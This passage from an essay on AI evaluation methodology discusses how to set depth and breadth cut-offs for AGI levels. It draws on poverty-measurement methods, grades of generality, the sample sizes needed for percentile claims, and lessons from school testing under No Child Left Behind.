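| 50% | Persons 2 and 3 | Pass at least three |
| 100% (intersection) | Person 3 | Pass at least one |

Alkire and colleagues point out that the two extremes give the same result whatever the weights are, but are very sensitive to which dimensions are included. The same is true of the minimum rule for AI. Alkire and colleagues also suggest choosing dimensions that are naturally about equally important, because complicated weights are hard to interpret.

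Researchers who use the method recalculate their results with other values of k to see which conclusions hold. In the example, Person 3 is poor at every value of k, Person 1 is poor at none, and the other two are poor at some. AI evaluators could likewise vary q and publish the largest value at which each system would still qualify for the level, instead of arguing about what "most" means.

As an example, the table gives that largest q, rounded, at two pass marks for the four models that Fourati compared on 17 benchmarks.

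| Model | Pass mark of 50% | Pass mark of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 29% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 41% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads at both pass marks, so no choice of q would put another model ahead of it. The order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 depends on the pass mark, so a claim that either one is broader needs a reason for using that pass mark. Varying q doesn't correct for a badly chosen list of tasks, because the list affects every column.

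Poverty researchers also noticed that a yes-or-no verdict hides improvement. If Person 3 gets access to sanitation, the number of poor people at k = 50% is still two. Alkire and colleagues therefore multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations among them. With Person 3's improvement, that figure falls from 50% × 75% = 37.5% to 50% × 62.5% = 31.25%. For a single AI system, the simplest counterpart is to publish the share of tasks passed next to the level, so readers can see progress between levels.

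Alkire and Foster's method can also measure how far each person falls below each cut-off. For example, Person 2's income of 300 is 40% below the cut-off of 500. This requires a scale with a true zero and equal steps, so it works for money but not for percentiles.

### Grading breadth in steps

Another response is to grade generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) object to the division between narrow and general systems in *Levels of AGI*. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting an AI agent's effects requires knowing how general it is. They apply a six-grade scale to four systems.

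| Grade | What the agent can do | Systems they rate |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

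The lower grades separate systems that *Levels of AGI* puts in the same column. AlphaGo and a self-driving car are both narrow in the original scheme, but the car has to combine many related skills. Moving from G.3 to G.4 requires mastering "the majority" of domains, so someone still has to list the domains and count them. The scale also sets no percentile for mastery, so the depth cut-off is undefined. G.3 covers everything from a few domains to just under half of them. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share that grade, even though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on every other property they consider.

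The share of tasks passed at each depth already gives a finer measure of breadth. The system in the five-task example passes 80% of tasks at the 50th percentile, 40% at the 90th and none at the 99th. Reporting these shares avoids having to define "most", but it requires a fixed list of tasks, and three numbers are harder to remember than one label.

### Publishing a profile and no level

Evaluators could also publish every result and award no level. Burnell and colleagues come close with their profile of ten faculties, which has no official pass rule. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues want levels, but they also ask developers to describe a model's stronger and weaker abilities in its documentation.

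For some safety questions, a profile is better than a single level. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues warn that a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous. A profile that rates both abilities would show this combination, but systems with and without it could get the same level if the level is based on most tasks.

Laws and contracts often need a condition that either holds or doesn't, and a list of ten numbers doesn't provide one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues wanted their levels to give regulators clear criteria, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars, and to link each level to particular risks. For instance, they expect widespread job displacement to become a concern at the Expert level. Without an agreed level to serve as a shared trigger, each regulator would have to choose a depth cut-off,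 a breadth cut-off and weights, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions from the same profile.

They would also often be unable to determine which of two systems is more advanced. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's car above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, power to affect its surroundings and complexity of goals, but below it on generality. With ten independent results per system, one system would beat the other on all ten in only 1 pair out of 512. Correlated results would make this more common, but many pairs would still have no clear order.

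Regulators do not need a general level when a risk comes from one property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would match oversight to that property, with continuous monitoring for highly autonomous agents and strict safety measures for those that act in the physical world. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) likewise collects separate measures for five aspects of agency, including autonomy and learning. Separate measures are less helpful for risks that come from breadth. A government preparing for AI to replace workers across many industries at once still has to decide how many kinds of work AI must be able to do to warrant action.

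## How much testing a verdict needs

A government preparing for mass automation could decide how many kinds of work a system must be able to do and still not know whether a particular system can do that many. Testers can compare the system with only some people on only some tasks, and a different sample of either might change the verdict. Assigning a system to a level with two cut-offs therefore involves two statistical claims, one about people and one about tasks.

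### How many people a depth claim needs

If a system outperforms a share p of the reference population, its chance of beating all n people in a random sample is pⁿ. A system exactly at the median would beat everyone in a sample of four 6.25% of the time, and everyone in a sample of five 3.1% of the time.

By convention, testers claim 95% confidence that a system exceeds a cut-off if a system exactly at the cut-off would do as well no more than 5% of the time. A system at the cut-off outperforms each of n randomly chosen people with probability pⁿ, where p is the percentile as a fraction, so testers need pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln p. The smallest sample is 5 people for the 50th percentile, 29 for the 90th and 299 for the 99th.

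A system that deserves a level may still lose to someone. Testers can allow for this by comparing it with more people.

| Cut-off | People to test if the system never loses | If it loses once | If it loses twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 90th percentile | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99th percentile | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to fix the number of people and the number of permitted losses in advance. If they keep recruiting until the tally looks good enough, they will certify systems that fall short of the threshold more than 5% of the time.

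With the smallest samples, testers would also often fail to certify systems that deserve the level. A system at the 95th percentile is clearly above the Expert cut-off, but its chance of beating 29 people out of 29 is only 0.95²⁹, or 23%. If it were at the 95th percentile on each of 100 tasks, testers would certify it on about 23 of them and wrongly conclude that it had not reached Expert level on "most tasks".

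Ignoring the uncertainty causes the opposite error. Suppose testers compare a system with ten people on each task, and count the task as passed at p = 90 if the system beats at least nine of them. A system at the 85th percentile would pass 54% of the time. If it is at the 85th percentile on every task, it will probably be rated Expert on most tasks, although it doesn't reach that level on any of them.

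Certifying many tasks takes a lot of work when each one has its own group of skilled people. If each task takes about seven hours, as in *GDPval*, comparing a system with 29 professionals on each of 100 tasks would take 20,300 hours of skilled work, or about a year's work for ten people. With 299 professionals per task, it would take 209,300 hours.

### Why no sample can show that a system outperforms everyone

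*Levels of AGI* requires a Level 5 system to outperform 100% of humans, which no sample of a practical size can establish. If a system beats everyone in a large random sample of n people, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it outperforms at least about 1 − 3/n of the population. If it beats 1,000 random people, as many as 3 in every 1,000 people could still be better than the system, or about 24 million worldwide.

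If only one person among eight billion outperforms the AI system, a random sample of n people misses that person with probability 1 − n / 8 billion. Testers would need to examine 7.6 billion people for a 95% chance of including that person.

Beating the best person in the sample is more practical, but the maximum is an uncertain standard, as Burnell and colleagues caution. It depends on a single person, and it rises as the sample grows. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 people is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 and the best of 10,000 is 3.9. A developer could make this test easier by recruiting fewer people.

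For some skills, testers can compare a system with the best people instead of a sample of people. Chess tournaments already rank the world's players, so a program that reliably beats the top few can almost certainly beat everyone else. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues use similar reasoning when they rate AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as superhuman because it outperforms the world's top scientists at this task. No such ranking exists for giving tactful advice or noticing what is missing from a picture, so this approach can't cover most cognitive tasks.

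### How many tasks a breadth claim needs

The same arithmetic applies to breadth, with random tasks in place of random people. To show that a system passes more than 90% of all tasks, testers need 29 tasks with no failures, 46 with one or 61 with two. On a test of 100 tasks, the system has to pass at least 96, because a system that passes exactly 90% of all tasks would get 95 or more right 5.8% of the time, which is above the 5% limit.

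A bare majority is easier to show, but a small test can still leave it in doubt. If a system passes 60 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, the 95% interval for the share of all tasks it would pass runs from about 50% to 69%. One common method puts the lower end at 50.2% and a more cautious one puts it at 49.7%, so whether the result supports a majority depends on the method. Passing 600 of 1,000 tasks narrows the interval to between 57% and 63%.

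Ten tasks provide very little evidence of breadth. Marcus and Brundage set the mark at eight successes out of ten. If their tasks were a random sample, that score would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Their case depends instead on the variety of the tasks.

Most benchmarks aren't random samples either, so these figures are best cases. An interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for how designers choose or add tasks.

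Related tasks also give less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose testers pick ten occupations at random and ten tasks from each. A system that fails one accounting task will probably fail others. Survey statisticians adjust for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 100 tasks give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval around a 60% pass rate then widens to 38–79%.

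### How wrong judgements change a count

These calculations assume that testers judge every pass and failure correctly. Suppose instead that a random 20% of their judgements are wrong. If the true share of passes is s, the measured share is 0.8s + 0.2(1 − s). The first term is the passes recorded correctly, and the second is the failures recorded as passes.

| True share of tasks passed | Measured share |
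|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 44% |

A noisy test understates a system most when the breadth requirement is strict. Random errors pull every share of passes toward 50%, but a system that truly passes most tasks will still tend to show a majority. If each verdict has an 80% chance of being correct, a system that truly passes everything will score 80% on average and miss a 90% requirement. The minimum rule, which requires a pass on every faculty, is the most vulnerable because a system that truly passes all ten would have only a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of getting ten passes.

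If testers know the error rate e, they can estimate the true share of passes as s = (measured share − e) / (1 − 2e). This correction also widens the uncertainty interval. For 74 passes in 100 tasks, the interval goes from about 65% to 82% before correction to between 74% and 100% after it.

Errors can also be biased in one direction. For example, the Center for AI Safety tried a lenient AI judge on the *Remote Labor Index*. If the human evaluators were right and the judge accepted all of GPT-5.5's acceptable work, it also accepted about 12% of the unacceptable work. Such errors inflate the share of tasks a system appears able to do, whatever the true share.

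Burnell and colleagues identify three main sources of uncertainty in a capability estimate. Poor prompts or too little variety among the tasks can make a test uninformative. A test may fail to isolate the ability it is supposed to measure. An AI system's results can also vary widely when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps.

Because results vary between attempts, the designer of a level has to specify how many attempts a system gets at each task and how many must succeed. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on every task. With one attempt each, it passes about 80% of the tasks. If it must succeed three times out of three, it passes about 51%, and if one success in three is enough, it passes about 99%. If the level requires passing 90% of tasks (q = 90%), the system would probably reach it only under the last rule.

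### Small gains near a cut-off

Even with perfect measurements, the number of tasks a system passes can change much faster or more slowly than its performance. Suppose a system's results across many tasks average the 42nd percentile, with a spread of 0.2 human standard deviations. It passes 16% of tasks at p = 50. If every result rises by 0.4 human standard deviations, the average moves to the 58th percentile and the system passes 84%. The same improvement from the 8th percentile to the 16th would add almost no passes.

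Uneven systems change more gradually, but the cut-off still affects how their progress looks. The next table shows successive versions of a system whose results have a spread of one standard deviation. Each new version improves by half a standard deviation on every task.

| Average result, in standard deviations above the median person | Tasks passed at p = 50 | Tasks passed at p = 90 |
|---|---|---|
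| −0.5 | 31% | 4% |
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 22% |
| 1.0 | 84% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 59% |

The system improves by the same amount with each version. Yet its progress seems to be slowing down at p = 50, where the last two versions add 15 and then 9 percentage points, and speeding up at p = 90, where they add 17 and then 20.

### What school tests showed about cut-offs

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 applied a similar way of counting to American schools. Each school had to get a minimum percentage of its students above a "proficient" cut score or face sanctions. In *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, Ho (2007) examined what such percentages show about progress. NAEP is a national test that samples students in every state and has three cut scores: Basic, Proficient and Advanced.

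The change in fourth-grade reading results from 2003 to 2005 depended heavily on the cut. Arizona's share of students above the cut rose by one percentage point or fell by two, depending on which of three cuts Ho used. Connecticut's share fell by one to five points. Ho showed these ranges for the first fifteen states in alphabetical order and considered them representative of the rest of his data.

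This is partly because most students score near the middle. When that large group reaches a cut score, many students cross it in a short time, and few are left to cross afterward. This changes the size of a trend, but its direction usually changes only if the spread of scores changes too.

An AI system could produce the same reversal if its results became more even across tasks. Suppose its average result rises from 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations above the median person, while the spread of its results shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The share of tasks it passes rises from 58% to 75% at p = 50 but falls from 14% to 7% at p = 90, so whether it has become broader depends on the cut-off.

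Ho proposed comparing whole distributions instead, using the probability that a random score from the later year is higher than a random score from the earlier one. This probability doesn't depend on a cut score, and it doesn't change when the scale is stretched or squeezed. The pooled win rate has the same two advantages for AI systems.

Publishing the share of tasks passed at several cut-offs also helps. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimated states' average scores and spreads from the number of students in each proficiency category. It left out states with a single cut score, because one cut can't reveal a change in spread. If an AI system passes 58% of tasks at p = 50 and 14% at p = 90, these shares imply an average of 0.2 and a spread of 1, assuming a bell curve. Either share alone would fit many combinations of average and spread.

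Cut scores also gave schools a reason to focus on some students over others, as Ho explained in an interview with Blagg (2011), in *Growth and Consequences*. If the cut is 30 points out of 50, a school with limited resources has the most to gain from students just below 30. It gets no credit for bringing very weak students almost up to the cut, and the system doesn't flag a strong student who slips badly but stays above it. Ho said researchers had used this incentive to explain unusually large gains among students near the middle. The counting rule gives AI developers the same incentive.

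Scores on state tests, which carry higher stakes for schools, have also risen faster than NAEP scores. The average difference is 0.05 standard deviations every two years, according to reardon and colleagues. Teaching to the test is one possible reason, though the tests may also measure somewhat different skills. The closest AI equivalent of a state test is a public benchmark that developers use in their marketing.

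Short-term trends are unreliable even when the samples are large. Reardon and colleagues estimate the reliability of NAEP's two-year trends at 0.45, so more than half of the variation between observed trends is error. Comparisons of successive AI models have the same problem. If one model passes 60 of 100 random tasks and the next passes 66 of a different 100, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −7 to +19 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows this interval.

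### What existing human baselines can support

All these calculations assume a good human sample, which AI evaluations often lack. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found widespread problems with human baselines, including small samples, samples of whoever was easiest to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and results with no stated uncertainty.

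The smallest samples can support only the lowest levels. The table shows the highest percentile that a tester can assign to a system with 95% confidence after it beats everyone in a random sample.

| People in the sample | Highest percentile supported | Highest level supported on that task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | Below Competent |
| 5 | 55th | Competent |
| 10 | 74th | Competent |
| 29 | 90th | Expert |
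| 100 | 97th | Expert |
| 299 | 99th | Exceptional |

*GDPval* compares a system with one professional per task, so a win supports only the claim that the system is at or above the 5th percentile on that task. The study by LeGris and colleagues has about ten people per puzzle, which could support a claim that a system is Competent at a puzzle, but not that it is Expert.

A larger sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong group. The 710 people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2021 would be enough to support a claim about the 99th percentile, but most of them were retaking the exam, so the claim would be about that group and not about lawyers.

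Comparing a system with people can be just as misleading when they answer different questions. Suppose the median person solves 80% of the easy half of a test and 40% of the hard half. If people answer only the easy half and the system answers everything, a system exactly at the median scores 60% against the median person's 80%, and seems far below Competent.

Better reporting would at least let readers see such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI model reports, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developers recruited them. It also asks what resources those people could use and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers without a baseline have to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

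Education researchers routinely collect samples large enough for the higher levels. For each state, grade and subject, NAEP typically tests about 1,750 students from about 100 schools. Students at the same school tend to get similar results, so the sample provides less information than 1,750 independent draws. If the correlation within schools were 0.2, it would be equivalent to about 400 independent draws, still more than the 299 required for the 99th percentile.

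Even 299 people would be too few for the most demanding profile that Burnell and colleagues describe, the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. A system that is truly at the 99.9th percentile on every faculty has a 74% chance of beating all 299 people on any given one. Its chance of beating them all on all ten could be as low as 5%, if different people outperform it on each faculty. With 3,000 people, testers could accept up to 20 losses on each faculty and still be 95% confident that the system exceeds the 99th percentile. The same system would lose to about three people per faculty on average, so it would almost always pass.
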